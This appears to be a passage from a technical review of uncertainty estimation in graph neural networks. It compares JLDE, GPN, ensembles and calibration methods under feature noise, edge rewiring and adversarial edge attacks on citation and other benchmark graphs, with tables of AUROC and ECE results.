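Information here means what can be learned about a node's label from its embedding, the node's vector of numbers at a given layer. The net loss can be negative, because neighbours may have kept information that the node's own embedding lost and can pass it back.

In a homophilic graph, the gain from more distant nodes is small, so the last layer contains nearly everything useful. In a heterophilic graph, each layer can carry different information, so a measure of familiarity should consider all layers together. The study's method, joint latent density estimation (JLDE), joins a node's embeddings from all layers into one vector and measures that vector's distance to its nearest neighbours among the reference nodes' vectors. A larger distance means higher epistemic uncertainty. Like GEBM, JLDE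 needs no retraining.

Scoring the layers together can reveal unusual combinations that averaging a separate score for each layer can miss. In the market with buyers, sellers and brokers, a trader might have the features of a typical seller and the contacts of a typical broker. Each layer's embedding could look familiar on its own, even though the combination had never occurred in training. On both heterophilic graphs in the study's comparison of layers, scoring the joint vector detected left-out classes better than using any single layer or averaging the separate scores. On CoraML, the last layer alone did just as well, as the theory predicts.

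The next table gives AUROCs for three scores from the same GNN. Mild noise imitates the average statistics of the real features, and extreme noise is standard Gaussian.

| Graph | Score | Left-out classes | Mild noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire (heterophilic) | Energy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| | Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| | JLDE | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Ratings (heterophilic) | Energy | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
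| | Ensemble | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| | JLDE | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| CoraML (homophilic) | Energy | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| | Ensemble | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| | JLDE | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

JLDE is best or tied for best in every column, but its advantage is often small. Mild noise on CoraML is nearly undetectable with any of the three scores. The information argument is also hard to test directly, because calculating how much neighbours repeat one another requires the true joint distribution of features and labels, which is unknown for real graphs.

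Plain energy detects extreme noise on CoraML with an AUROC of 0.94 in this study, but only 0.26 with the standard GCN in the GEBM tests. A likely explanation is that the GNN here includes layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector to a standard size. Multiplying very large features by ten then hardly changes the output, so the logits cannot grow without limit and the theorem of Hein and colleagues no longer applies. The risk of extreme confidence therefore varies among GNNs, depending on details of their architecture.

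JLDE might also detect some of the rewiring that GPN misses. If a genetics paper's links all led to astronomy papers, its representations in early layers could still reflect its own abstract while those in later layers reflected its new neighbours, and that combination should be rare in a homophilic graph. The study did not rewire any edges, so this is untested.

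## Experiments that perturb node features

The theorems about ReLU networks and GPN describe features that grow without limit. Experiments with finite noise measure the effects in trained models. On the citation graph CoraML, Gaussian noise in the features of some papers cut a plain GCN's accuracy on those papers to 18%. The GCN also gave a noisy paper higher confidence than an intact one about 91% of the time.

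### Raising the dose of damage

The design of these experiments comes from image classification. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues corrupted test images in steps of increasing severity, for example by rotating digits or blurring photographs. They left the trained models unchanged and measured accuracy and calibration at each step. A trustworthy model may lose accuracy as the corruption increases, but its confidence should fall at the same rate. Calibration worsened along with accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did little to prevent this, and ensembles performed best overall.

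Stadler and colleagues adapted this design to graphs in two ways. Their single-node test replaces the features of one node at a time, leaves all others intact, and compares the node's uncertainty before and after. Their growing-share test replaces the features of more and more nodes, up to 99%, and tracks accuracy, ECE and average uncertainty. In the six-paper example, the single-node test would score only B, whose file is faulty. The growing-share test would also count A and C, which get the wrong topic because of B.

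Both tests use two kinds of noise. Bernoulli noise sets each word feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a real paper could have either value. Gaussian noise draws each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which produces values that no real paper has, such as −0.7. On CoraML, Bernoulli noise gives a paper far more words than any real abstract has, although Stadler and colleagues describe it as a small perturbation.

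### One damaged node at a time

The table shows results from the single-node test on CoraML. Accuracy covers only the noisy nodes, and AUROC measures how well each score separates noisy nodes from intact ones.

| Model and score | Bernoulli: accuracy | Bernoulli: AUROC | Gaussian: accuracy | Gaussian: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, low confidence | 78.9% | 0.64 | 18.4% | 0.09 |
| GCN, energy | 78.9% | 0.66 | 18.4% | 0.003 |
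| GCN with dropout, epistemic | 77.8% | 0.50 | 18.3% | 0.71 |
| Ten GCNs, epistemic | 78.0% | 0.57 | 21.0% | 0.65 |
| GPN, epistemic with network effects | 81.0% | 0.55 | 81.5% | 0.57 |
| GPN, epistemic from own features | 81.0% | 0.89 | 81.5% | 1.00 |

CoraML has seven classes, so 18% accuracy is not much better than guessing. In the GCN, the noise outweighs the reliable information from neighbours, whereas GPN assigns almost no evidence to the noisy features. GPN's accuracy is about the same under both kinds of noise, because a node that contributes no evidence cannot make the predictions any worse.

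The energy score's AUROC of 0.003 means it ranked almost every noisy node as more familiar than almost every intact one. Reversing the score would make it detect Gaussian noise almost perfectly, but nobody could know in advance that it needed reversing. In the same study, energy detected nodes from left-out classes with an AUROC of 0.83, so the reversed score would have tended to rank those nodes as familiar.

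GPN's score with network effects hardly detects the noise, as Stadler and colleagues expected for isolated noisy nodes. The score reflects the support behind the final prediction, which is correct four times out of five, so an AUROC near 0.5 is reasonable. A high AUROC would matter far more for the GCN, because most of its predictions for noisy nodes are wrong.

GPN is more accurate mainly under Gaussian noise. With Bernoulli noise, a plain GCN classified more of the noisy nodes correctly than GPN did, both on CiteSeer, another citation graph (71% vs. 65%), and on the co-authorship graph Coauthor CS (89% vs. 84%). With Gaussian noise, GPN scored 67% to GCN's 18% on CiteSeer and 84% to 13% on Coauthor CS. Someone who expects only mild damage to the features could reasonably prefer GCN, the simpler model.

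The GCN's collapse also depends on the graph. On OGBN Arxiv, it still correctly classified 51% of nodes with Gaussian noise and 66% of those with Bernoulli noise, and the energy score's AUROC was 0.49. The node features in that graph are averaged word embeddings, which are continuous, so Gaussian noise differs less from them. Its nodes also have about 14 neighbours on average, compared with five or six in CoraML, and more neighbours dilute the noise.

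The appendix by Stadler and colleagues defines the epistemic uncertainty of dropout and ensembles as one divided by the variance of the predictions, but a later study suggests that this is a misprint. The formula would count disagreement as certainty, so if the calculations had followed it, a reported AUROC of 0.65 for disagreement would really be 0.35. Meneghini and colleagues also tested ensembles of ten GCNs on Gaussian noise, using the standard measure of disagreement. On six graphs that both studies cover, the two AUROCs fall on the same side of 0.5, for example 0.38 and 0.19 on PubMed, and 0.79 and 0.85 on Coauthor CS. This agreement would be unlikely if the earlier scores were reversed. The results also show that disagreement is unreliable, since it detects Gaussian noise fairly well on Coauthor CS but does worse than chance on PubMed.

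### Damaging a growing share of the graph

In the test that added Gaussian noise to a growing share of CoraML's nodes, the accuracy of Stadler and colleagues' GPN fell by less than 5% when 80% of the nodes were noisy. The other models' accuracy fell by more than 50% when only 20% of the nodes were noisy. Unlike the other models, GPN also stayed calibrated when a large share of the nodes was noisy.

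A calculation that is not in the paper makes both results less surprising. A typical CoraML paper has about five neighbours, so one round of averaging combines about six abstracts. If 20% of abstracts are noisy at random, the chance that at least one of the six is noisy is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%, and one extreme abstract can be enough to mislead a GCN. If 80% are noisy, the chance that at least one is sound is also 74%. A single sound abstract can be enough for GPN, which is more likely to reach one because it spreads evidence over longer distances.

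GPN's calibration can survive because, as in the earlier count model, losing evidence barely lowers confidence as long as the remaining evidence agrees.

The paper contradicts itself about GPN's epistemic uncertainty. The main text reports that average epistemic uncertainty "consistently decreases" as more nodes become noisy and calls this desirable, although the axioms require the opposite. However, the caption of the corresponding figure describes the plotted quantity as epistemic confidence, and the appendix states that GPN becomes more epistemically uncertain. The main text also contrasts GPN with the other models, which "dangerously become more certain" as their accuracy falls, and this contrast makes sense only if GPN becomes less certain. The main text probably describes a falling confidence curve and says "uncertainty" by mistake. GPN's uncertainty rose with the number of noisy nodes,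 as its evidence formula implies.

The behaviour of the other models matters more to an operator. Someone monitoring a GCN's average certainty would see it rise while the GCN was failing. GPN's average evidence would at least move in the right direction, but it would fall long before accuracy did, so it could not be used to estimate accuracy.

### A noise sweep on five real graphs

Bahi ran a similar test on five graphs whose homophily ranges from 0.05 to 0.84. Bahi trained a logistic regression on clean features averaged over neighbourhoods of several sizes, froze it, and then added increasingly strong noise to the features. Bahi measured the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident.

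The gap rose steadily with the noise. On Minesweeper, a graph with two classes, it went from +0.07 to +0.29. On Roman Empire, which has 18 classes and almost no homophily, it went from −0.07 to +0.57, so the model's confidence ended up 57 percentage points above its accuracy.

On Roman Empire the gap changes sign, although Bahi writes that it never does. The theory behind the experiment predicts that noise can cause only overconfidence, but it assumes a model that is calibrated before the shift, and on Roman Empire the model began underconfident. When a model starts underconfident, noise can improve calibration before it causes overconfidence, as rewiring can. With the values used earlier for the exactly solvable model, a calibration slope of 1.5 falls to 1 when the added noise has 82% of the original variance.

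Another of Bahi's results supports this explanation. At one fixed noise level, a temperature fitted on the clean graph raised ECE on Roman Empire from 0.145 to 0.206, but lowered it on the other four graphs. A temperature that corrects underconfidence raises the model's confidence, which worsens calibration once noise has made the model overconfident. The sweep therefore supports a narrower claim than Bahi's: noise always pushes the gap upwards, but whether a noisy model is overconfident also depends on its calibration before the noise was added.

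On Questions, the fifth graph in the sweep, which has two classes, accuracy was 97% and the gap barely changed. Bahi explains this by saying that the theory predicts a small gap where accuracy is high. But for a given signal-to-noise ratio, the formula predicts a larger drop in the slope at the homophily of Questions (0.84) than at Minesweeper's (0.68). Class imbalance is a more likely reason. Bahi notes elsewhere that the classes in Questions are very unequal in size, and a model that nearly always predicts the common class stays accurate and confident however noisy the features are.

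### What detecting noise proves

Detecting Gaussian noise with a perfect AUROC doesn't require a neural network. Word features are never negative, and standard Gaussian noise makes about half of them negative, so a rule that flags any paper with a negative feature would detect all the noise. Counting the different words in each abstract would also detect Bernoulli noise on CoraML with an AUROC of 1.00, because the longest abstract in the graph has 176 different words and a noisy one has about 1,440. GPN's score from a node's own features reached only 0.89. When Stadler and colleagues varied the number of layers in GPN's density model, the best setting detected Bernoulli noise with an AUROC of 0.94, but accuracy on the clean graph fell from 82% to 76%.

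Passing such a test still has some value, since the energy score fails it. It shows that a model retains an obvious sign of a fault, but not that it would detect a subtle one, such as an abstract attached to the wrong paper, where the features would look normal.

Real graphs contain some damaged features, and GPN seems to find them. Among the CoraML papers with the least evidence from their own features, Stadler and colleagues list one whose whole abstract is "Internal Report 97-01" and others made up of report numbers and dates. These resemble real extraction faults much more closely than random noise does. But they are selected examples, and nobody counted how many such papers GPN missed. When the uncertainty score included network effects, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers lay outside the largest connected part of the graph, so this score mostly picked out poorly connected papers.

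Detecting noise also doesn't make a model better at recognising its own mistakes. On the clean CoraML graph, GPN's confidence separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.81, the same as a plain GCN's, and its epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.78. An editor deciding which papers to check would therefore gain nothing from using GPN instead of a GCN on this graph unless the features were damaged.

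In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues asked whether epistemic uncertainty is the right score for detecting shifted nodes. They tested nine evidential models, which output Dirichlet distributions, on the citation graph PubMed. For the noise tests, they chose 100 nodes and replaced the features of one node at a time. The table gives AUROCs for four of the models.

| Model | Left-out classes: aleatoric / epistemic | Bernoulli: aleatoric / epistemic | Gaussian: aleatoric / epistemic | Accuracy on Gaussian-noise nodes |
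|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 82% |
| LOP-GPN | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 78% |
| CUQ-GNN with PageRank spreading | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.94 / 0.99 | 30% |
| S-BGCN-K | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.29 | 0.001 / 1.00 | 40% |

Epistemic uncertainty was the best score for detecting Gaussian noise in all nine models, but it was the best for Bernoulli noise in only four and for left-out classes in only three. In the other cases, aleatoric or total uncertainty did as well or better. A definition of epistemic uncertainty based on detecting unfamiliar nodes would therefore often fit aleatoric uncertainty better.

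The last column shows the same trade-off as the earlier CoraML tests. The two models that detect Gaussian noise best also misclassify most of the noisy nodes. The comparison uses GPN's output after it has combined information from neighbouring nodes. It omits the score based only on a node's own features, which detected this noise perfectly in the 2021 tests.

The choice of measure for epistemic uncertainty can reverse a result. Stadler and colleagues tested a model from the same family as S-BGCN-K, using its total Dirichlet count as the measure of certainty. On CoraML with Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 0.014. Meneghini and colleagues instead measured how much S-BGCN-K's predictions varied when dropout switched off random units, and the AUROC was 1.00. The two studies differ in other details, but the change of measure is probably the main reason for the gap. Extreme features produce large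 counts, which look like strong evidence, but they also make the predictions vary widely when the network changes slightly.

### Whether uncertainty shrinks as the graph grows

Meneghini and colleagues propose a different test, based on the idea that more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. A researcher generates a large graph, cuts out a series of nested smaller ones, and trains a new model on each. The labelled nodes are nested too, so each larger graph keeps all the information in the smaller ones and adds more. The process that generates the graphs must also avoid the problem mentioned earlier, in which a piece cut from a large graph differs in distribution from a small graph.

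A model is called consistent if it meets two conditions. Its average epistemic uncertainty must never rise as the graph grows, and must fall at some point. Its distribution over class probabilities must approach the best possible prediction for each node. At that limit, epistemic uncertainty is zero and only real ambiguity between the classes remains.

GPN, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN cannot meet this standard, because the entropy weight λ in their training loss fixes the ideal amount of evidence regardless of the size of the graph. Meneghini and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the ideal Dirichlet counts for GPN and CUQ-GNN are:

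count for class c = 1 + (true probability of class c)/λ

LOP-GPN follows the same formula for each distribution it mixes, but with a weighted average of nearby nodes' probabilities in place of the true probability. The next table shows the formula's results for a node with an 80% true probability of belonging to the first of two classes. The node's real aleatoric uncertainty is 0.500 nats.

| λ | Ideal counts | Predicted probability | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
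|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (9, 3) | 75% | 0.523 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | (81, 21) | 79% | 0.504 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | (801, 201) | 80% | 0.501 | 0.0005 |

Each tenfold cut in λ reduces the epistemic uncertainty roughly tenfold, although the model has learned nothing new. A large λ also moves the prediction towards 50%, which changes the aleatoric uncertainty.

The experiments used two kinds of synthetic graph, both with seven classes and 12 features per node. In one, the chance of a link falls smoothly with the distance between two nodes' hidden positions. In the other, nodes belong to blocks and are linked more densely within blocks than between them. For each kind, Meneghini and colleagues generated 20 sequences of graphs, growing from 500 to 10,000 nodes. The epistemic uncertainty of CUQ-GNN stayed roughly constant, like that of GPN and LOP-GPN. Varying λ on the same 10,000-node graph changed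 the aleatoric uncertainty substantially, even though the real ambiguity stayed the same.

S-BGCN-K did better, with epistemic uncertainty that fell but remained well above zero. Its training uses a prior that counts nearby labelled nodes, so its evidence can grow with the graph. One possible reason for the remaining uncertainty is dropout at a fixed rate, which can keep predictions varying however much data the model has seen. The prior also weights neighbours by a hand-chosen formula, so the prediction is not guaranteed to converge to the right probabilities.

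Some of these models fitted the synthetic data badly, which weakens the experimental evidence. On the graphs with smoothly varying links, GPN classified only 56% of nodes correctly, and one GPN variant reached 16%, barely better than guessing among seven classes. But CUQ-GNN with PageRank spreading reached 94% on the same graphs and its uncertainty stayed flat too, so poor fit cannot fully explain the flat uncertainty.

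These findings do not contradict GPN's results with noisy features, because the growing-share test damages the inputs of one trained model, whereas the growth test retrains the model on more data. The findings do show that absolute uncertainty values can't be meaningfully compared between models. On Coauthor CS, average epistemic uncertainty was 0.000004 for GPN and 0.53 for LOP-GPN, so a threshold chosen for one would be useless for the other.

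### Ensembles trained on redrawn graphs

As an alternative, Meneghini and colleagues propose a graph bootstrap ensemble, which is trained on redrawn versions of the graph. To estimate the chance of a link between papers A and D, the method calculates what share of the 20 papers most similar to A link to D, and what share of the 20 most similar to D link to A. It then averages the two shares. If 5 of the 20 papers most like A link to D, and 7 of the 20 most like D link to A, the estimate is (0.25 + 0.35)/2 = 0.30. To redraw the graph, the method includes each possible link at random with its estimated probability.

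Four networks train on each of the 25 redrawn graphs, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty splits into disagreement between the graphs and disagreement between the four networks on the same graph. On the graphs with smoothly varying links, both parts shrank as the graph grew. The total fell by 91% for APPNP, close to the 94% for GCNs, while ordinary ensembles showed no consistent fall. Redrawing the graph therefore added a new source of disagreement but also made networks with different starting points agree more as data accumulated. On the graphs with blocks, GCNs and APPNP gave similar results, but for graph attention networks the uncertainty fell by only 34% overall and rose again after an intermediate size.

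The evidence for these ensembles is promising but limited to favourable conditions, and nobody has proved that they are consistent. In the synthetic experiments, the method measured similarity between nodes using their true hidden positions, which are unknown in real data. The synthetic graphs are also far denser than most real ones, which makes link probabilities much easier to estimate. In the largest graphs with smoothly varying links, each node has about 1,245 neighbours, compared with five or six in CoraML.

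On real graphs, the method measures similarity by shared neighbours, and the redrawn graphs differ noticeably from the originals. Homophily falls from 0.79 to 0.60 on CoraML and from 0.74 to 0.45 on CiteSeer. The next table compares ordinary and bootstrap ensembles of GCNs. It gives accuracy on intact nodes and, in the last three columns, AUROCs for detecting noisy nodes.

| Graph | Ensemble | Accuracy | Gaussian, epistemic | Bernoulli, epistemic | Bernoulli, aleatoric |
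|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | Ordinary | 82% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| | Bootstrap | 69% | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| CiteSeer | Ordinary | 71% | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| | Bootstrap | 67% | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| PubMed | Ordinary | 85% | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| | Bootstrap | 83% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The bootstrap greatly improves detection of Gaussian noise, but it makes the epistemic score worse at detecting Bernoulli noise on all three graphs, and it lowers accuracy. On CiteSeer, the epistemic score ranks a node with Bernoulli noise as more certain than an intact one 85% of the time. This may be because all the networks give such a node similar, nearly even probabilities, which would be consistent with the high aleatoric AUROC. The epistemic score is low when the networks' predictions are similar, even if each prediction is uncertain.

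Detecting Gaussian noise does not help these ensembles classify the noisy nodes either. On CoraML, the bootstrap ensemble of GCNs classified only 28% of them correctly. The method redraws links but keeps every node's features, so the noisy features are the same in all 25 graphs. To represent uncertainty about the features, it would have to redraw them too.

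## Experiments that rewire edges, at random and by attack

In the exactly solvable model, rewiring half the edges at random lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points but mean confidence by only 6. Experiments on real graphs mostly show changes in the same direction, but few measure confidence and accuracy together. Edges that an attacker chooses can do more damage than random ones, and some attacks are designed to change confidence without changing the predicted classes.

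### Random rewiring in the Graph Posterior Network tests

Stadler and colleagues moved a growing share of each graph's edges, up to 99%, to random places without retraining the models. They plotted accuracy and both kinds of uncertainty, but not ECE. Aleatoric uncertainty rose for every model, as the axiom on conflict requires. In their appendix, they measure aleatoric uncertainty by the probability of the predicted class, so this shows only that average confidence fell. A model can still be badly overconfident if its accuracy fell more than its confidence.

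GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. Stadler and colleagues call this reasonable because the average evidence in a node's neighbourhood also stays constant. Moving edges only changes which nodes' evidence goes into each average. Some nodes gain familiar neighbours and others lose them, and these changes roughly cancel over the whole graph.

A constant average can hide large changes in individual scores, which may matter to someone who wants the scores to warn of a shift. Suppose 90 papers on known topics have 20 units of evidence each, and 10 papers on virology, an unknown topic, have none. Each group cites only its own papers. If a paper's final evidence is the average over its neighbours, the known papers score 20, the virology papers score 0, and the overall average is 18. After completely random rewiring, every paper scores about 18. The overall average is still 18, but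 the scores no longer distinguish the virology papers from the rest, and each virology paper now appears well supported.

The fall in average confidence could instead be used as a warning, but it would not show whether the edges were wrong, because confidence also falls when many genuinely interdisciplinary papers arrive.

The earlier count model gives an idea of the missing calibration results. Each paper has ten neighbours with clear abstracts, which contribute 18 counts for their own topic and 2 for the other. The model averages these counts and adds a prior of (1, 1).

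| Edges rewired | Evidence | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 72% | 98% |
| A quarter | 22 | 67% | 93% |
| Half | 22 | 63% | 83% |
| All | 22 | 59% | 50% |

This model starts out underconfident, because two neighbours out of ten with a different label lower its confidence a lot but rarely change the majority. Rewiring half the edges narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy from 26 points to 20, even though the predictions get worse. The model becomes overconfident only when most edges are random, and even then much less so than the linear GNN, which is still 85% confident on a fully random graph.

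The real GPN also seems to be underconfident on some graphs before any rewiring. On the unperturbed Coauthor CS graph, its accuracy was 86.9% and its ECE was 0.189. Overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, 0.131, to ECE, so underconfidence must contribute at least 0.058. The same argument applies to Amazon Photos and Coauthor Physics. Mild rewiring could therefore lower ECE on these graphs, as in the solvable model.

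### A rewiring test on five graphs

Bahi did measure calibration under rewiring, on the same five graphs as in the noise test. Rewiring 75% of the edges doubled ECE on Minesweeper from 0.07 to 0.14. Calibration barely changed on Questions and Tolokers, whose classes are very unequal in size. Bahi argues that random edges in such graphs often join nodes of the same class anyway, so rewiring changes homophily little. On all five graphs, a single temperature fitted to the true labels of the rewired graph reduced ECE to 0.03 or less.

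Bahi concludes that rewiring affects calibration through the change in homophily, but Minesweeper is a counterexample. Its nodes are the squares of a game board, its edges join adjacent squares, and a randomly chosen fifth of the squares hold mines. Two adjacent squares therefore belong to the same class with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is the homophily Bahi lists for the graph. Two squares picked at random match with the same probability, so rewiring leaves the homophily at 0.68. Yet Bahi reports that ECE doubled on this graph.

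A better explanation is that, for about half the squares, the features give the number of mines on adjacent squares. Rewiring replaces those neighbours with random squares, which the count doesn't describe. This kind of damage can't occur in the block model, which assumes that a node's features carry no information about its neighbours beyond what its class does. Measuring homophily can therefore miss an edge shift that destroys most of the useful information in a graph. Anyone monitoring a real graph would also need to check whether features still relate to neighbours as they did in training.

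### Adding and deleting edges

In the solvable model, deleting, adding and rewiring edges have quite different effects on calibration, but experiments rarely separate them.

Tae and colleagues randomly added or removed between 5% and 50% of the edges in five graphs, without reporting additions and removals separately. They refitted each calibration method with labels from the changed graph, so their results show how well a model can be recalibrated after the shift. Calibration might be much worse without refitting. The table gives ECE for ordinary temperature scaling and for their own method, HoTS, which sets a temperature for each node.

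| Graph | Temperature scaling: unchanged → 50% | HoTS: unchanged → 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.4% → 4.2% | 2.3% → 3.0% |
| CiteSeer | 3.1% → 3.8% | 2.8% → 3.9% |
| Coauthor CS | 1.5% → 2.4% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| Chameleon (heterophilic) | 12.6% → 3.3% | 9.6% → 5.4% |
| Squirrel (heterophilic) | 7.9% → 3.9% | 5.1% → 0.7% |

On the three homophilic graphs, recalibration worked almost as well after the damage as before it. Temperature scaling degraded more than HoTS on Coauthor CS. Both methods lost about 0.8 points on Cora, although Tae and colleagues write that temperature scaling degraded more there too.

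On the two heterophilic graphs, ECE fell as the damage increased. Tae and colleagues suggest that random changes remove a structure that had made calibration difficult. They may be right, but the results table doesn't include accuracy, and a model that is close to guessing is easy to calibrate. An ECE of 0.7% on Squirrel could therefore come from predictions that are well calibrated but barely more accurate than chance.

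*Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests edge deletion alone, using a method that predicts numerical values with an interval around each. On random graphs with some edges deleted, the share of true values inside its intervals went from 0.84 to 0.91, and the intervals stayed fairly narrow. An older method's intervals missed far more of the true values. This shows that a graph model's uncertainty estimates can remain reliable when edges are missing, but the width of an interval is not the same as confidence in a class. The solvable model's prediction that deletion causes overconfidence in node classification still needs a direct test on real graphs.

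### Why chosen edges do more harm

Random edge changes partly cancel out. Some new edges join nodes of the same class and do no harm, and the misleading ones push a node's prediction towards different classes. An attacker can choose changes that all push the prediction towards the same wrong class.

The next table uses the solvable model to show how much this matters. The attacker replaces links within a class with links to the other class, while each node keeps ten neighbours. The attack figures come from extending Bahi's equations in the same way as for the earlier figures on random rewiring.

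| Edges moved | New endpoints | Homophily | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 93% | 93% |
| A quarter | Random | 0.725 | 90% | 86% |
| A quarter | Other class | 0.55 | 85% | 59% |
| Half | Random | 0.65 | 87% | 75% |
| Half | Other class | 0.30 | 89% | 18% |

Deliberately moving a quarter of the edges does more damage than moving half of them at random. In this model, random rewiring can only pull homophily towards one half, but an attacker can push it below one half, where a typical node's neighbours give evidence for the wrong class. Mean confidence then starts to rise again because that evidence becomes more consistent. Between the two attacks in the table, accuracy falls by 41 points and confidence rises by 4.

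Confidence does not always recover like this when there are many classes. Stadler and colleagues also tested DICE, an attack that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, on graphs with 3 to 40 classes. Every model's aleatoric uncertainty rose. One likely reason is that DICE picks a node's new neighbours from any of the wrong classes, so they belong to a mix of classes.

An attacker can also concentrate the changes on a few nodes. Gosch and colleagues note that researchers often limit attacks to a small percentage of a graph's edges. On Cora, 5% of the edges is about 263 changes. If these were spread at random, the average node would be involved in only about 0.2 of them. An attacker could instead give 65 selected nodes four extra links each, enough to double the number of neighbours an average node has. A small limit for the whole graph can therefore allow an attacker complete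 control of the neighbourhoods they target.

### Attacks on confidence

Most research on attacks measures how many predicted labels change. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change the model's confidence in its prediction for a node while keeping the predicted class the same. Accuracy doesn't change, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. In the paper's fraud example, the score of a fraudulent account drops from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but the case may now go to a human reviewer instead of triggering an automatic response.

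Their attacker knows the model and can change only the target node's own links. In a comparison on 100 nodes, random changes lowered confidence by 0.24 on average, and the most effective chosen changes lowered it by 0.36. Choosing the changes therefore increased the drop by about half, a smaller advantage than in the example above. One reason may be that conflicting evidence is enough to lower confidence, and most random links in a graph with several classes add some. To change a label, the new links have to favour one particular class.

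The next table shows ECE for GCNs with temperature scaling before an attack, after the strongest attack that lowers confidence, and after the strongest attack that raises it.

| Graph | Before | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| CiteSeer | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.062 |

Attacks that lower confidence increased ECE more on all four graphs. On two much larger graphs, ECE after such an attack was only 0.016 (OGBN Arxiv) and 0.006 (Reddit).

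Dang and colleagues present a theorem about the ECE that a perfect attack would cause. If an attacker could lower every confidence to 1/K, the minimum with K classes, ECE would be the accuracy minus 1/K. A model with seven classes and 87% accuracy would then have an ECE of 0.73. The ECE would be higher for a more accurate model, and also for one with more classes, because its minimum confidence is lower.

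The theorem makes the same claim for attacks that raise confidence, but this part conflicts with the usual definition of ECE. If every prediction had 100% confidence, ECE would equal the error rate, which is 0.13 for the same model, so a more accurate model would be less exposed. The theorem's formula instead gives ((K − 2) × accuracy + 1)/K. For a perfect classifier with K = 7 classes, that is 0.86, although a classifier that is always right and always 100% confident is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0.

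The smaller effect on ECE doesn't make these attacks less dangerous. If an attacker raised every confidence to 100%, a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would send none, and every error would go unreviewed. An attack that lowers confidence takes up reviewers' time, but the cases still reach them.

More elaborate calibration methods gave little protection. After confidence-lowering attacks on Cora, ECE was 0.089 with a single temperature and between 0.108 and 0.125 with three methods that use the graph to adjust confidence. Such methods use information from the links that the attacker controls. The exception was DCGC, which gives more weight to informative edges and had an ECE of 0.028. But its ECE was 0.047 before any attack and fell after both kinds of attack. The attacks may not have accounted for how DCGC reweights edges, and one designed to do so could do more harm.

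These experiments cover GCNs with ordinary softmax outputs, so they do not show whether a separate epistemic score would stay reliable. Dang and colleagues review studies outside graphs in which Dirichlet-based models lose reliable uncertainty estimates under deliberate perturbations, and one attack can disrupt all the major kinds of uncertainty estimate without changing any prediction. GPN has a similar known weakness, because both its scores return to normal once all of a node's links lead to the same wrong class, as in the example with five neighbours.

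### When new edges should change the answer

All these experiments treat the original label as correct after the edges change. If the new links are real, a model that keeps its old answer may be what Gosch and colleagues call over-robust.

One definition of over-robustness compares a model with a reference classifier that always gives the right answer. A model is over-robust at a node if both give the same answer on the original graph, but changing the edges changes only the reference's answer. In an adversarial example, only the model's answer changes. Most robustness studies count only changed predictions, so they treat over-robustness as robustness.

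The reference has to come from a graph generated by known rules. Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes from a two-class block model, in which each node has about as many links within its class and to the other class as a node in Cora has within and between classes. They then added test nodes one at a time and classified each from its features, its links and the labels of all the other nodes. Because the generating probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the most probable class for each test node. They varied the distance between the class centres from 0.1 to 5 standard deviations to control how much a node's features reveal about its class.

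A two-class example shows how to work out when rewiring changes the right answer. Nodes are linked with a probability of 0.63% within a class and 0.15% between classes, so a link to a labelled node multiplies the odds in favour of that node's class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. In log-odds, each link to a node in the true class adds 1.44, and each link to a node in the other class subtracts 1.44. If the centres of the two classes' features are one standard deviation apart, an average node's features add 0.5 in favour of its true class. With three labelled neighbours in its own class and one in the other, the node's total is 2 × 1.44 + 0.5 = 3.4, which gives its true class a probability of 97%.

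The table adds links to the other class one at a time. The last column covers the case where half of all recorded links are random errors, which reduces the factor for each link from 4.2 to 1.9.

| Added links | Probability of the original class, all links real | Same, half the links random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 85% |
| 1 | 87% | 76% |
| 2 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 28% | 47% |
| 4 | 9% | 32% |

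The right answer changes at the third added link in both columns. With centres five standard deviations apart, the features alone would add 12.5, and the right answer would change at the eleventh added link. This explains the earlier result that a few added links often change the right answer when features are weak and rarely do when they are strong. With centres one standard deviation apart, adding two more links than a node originally had changed the right answer for 99.4% of nodes.

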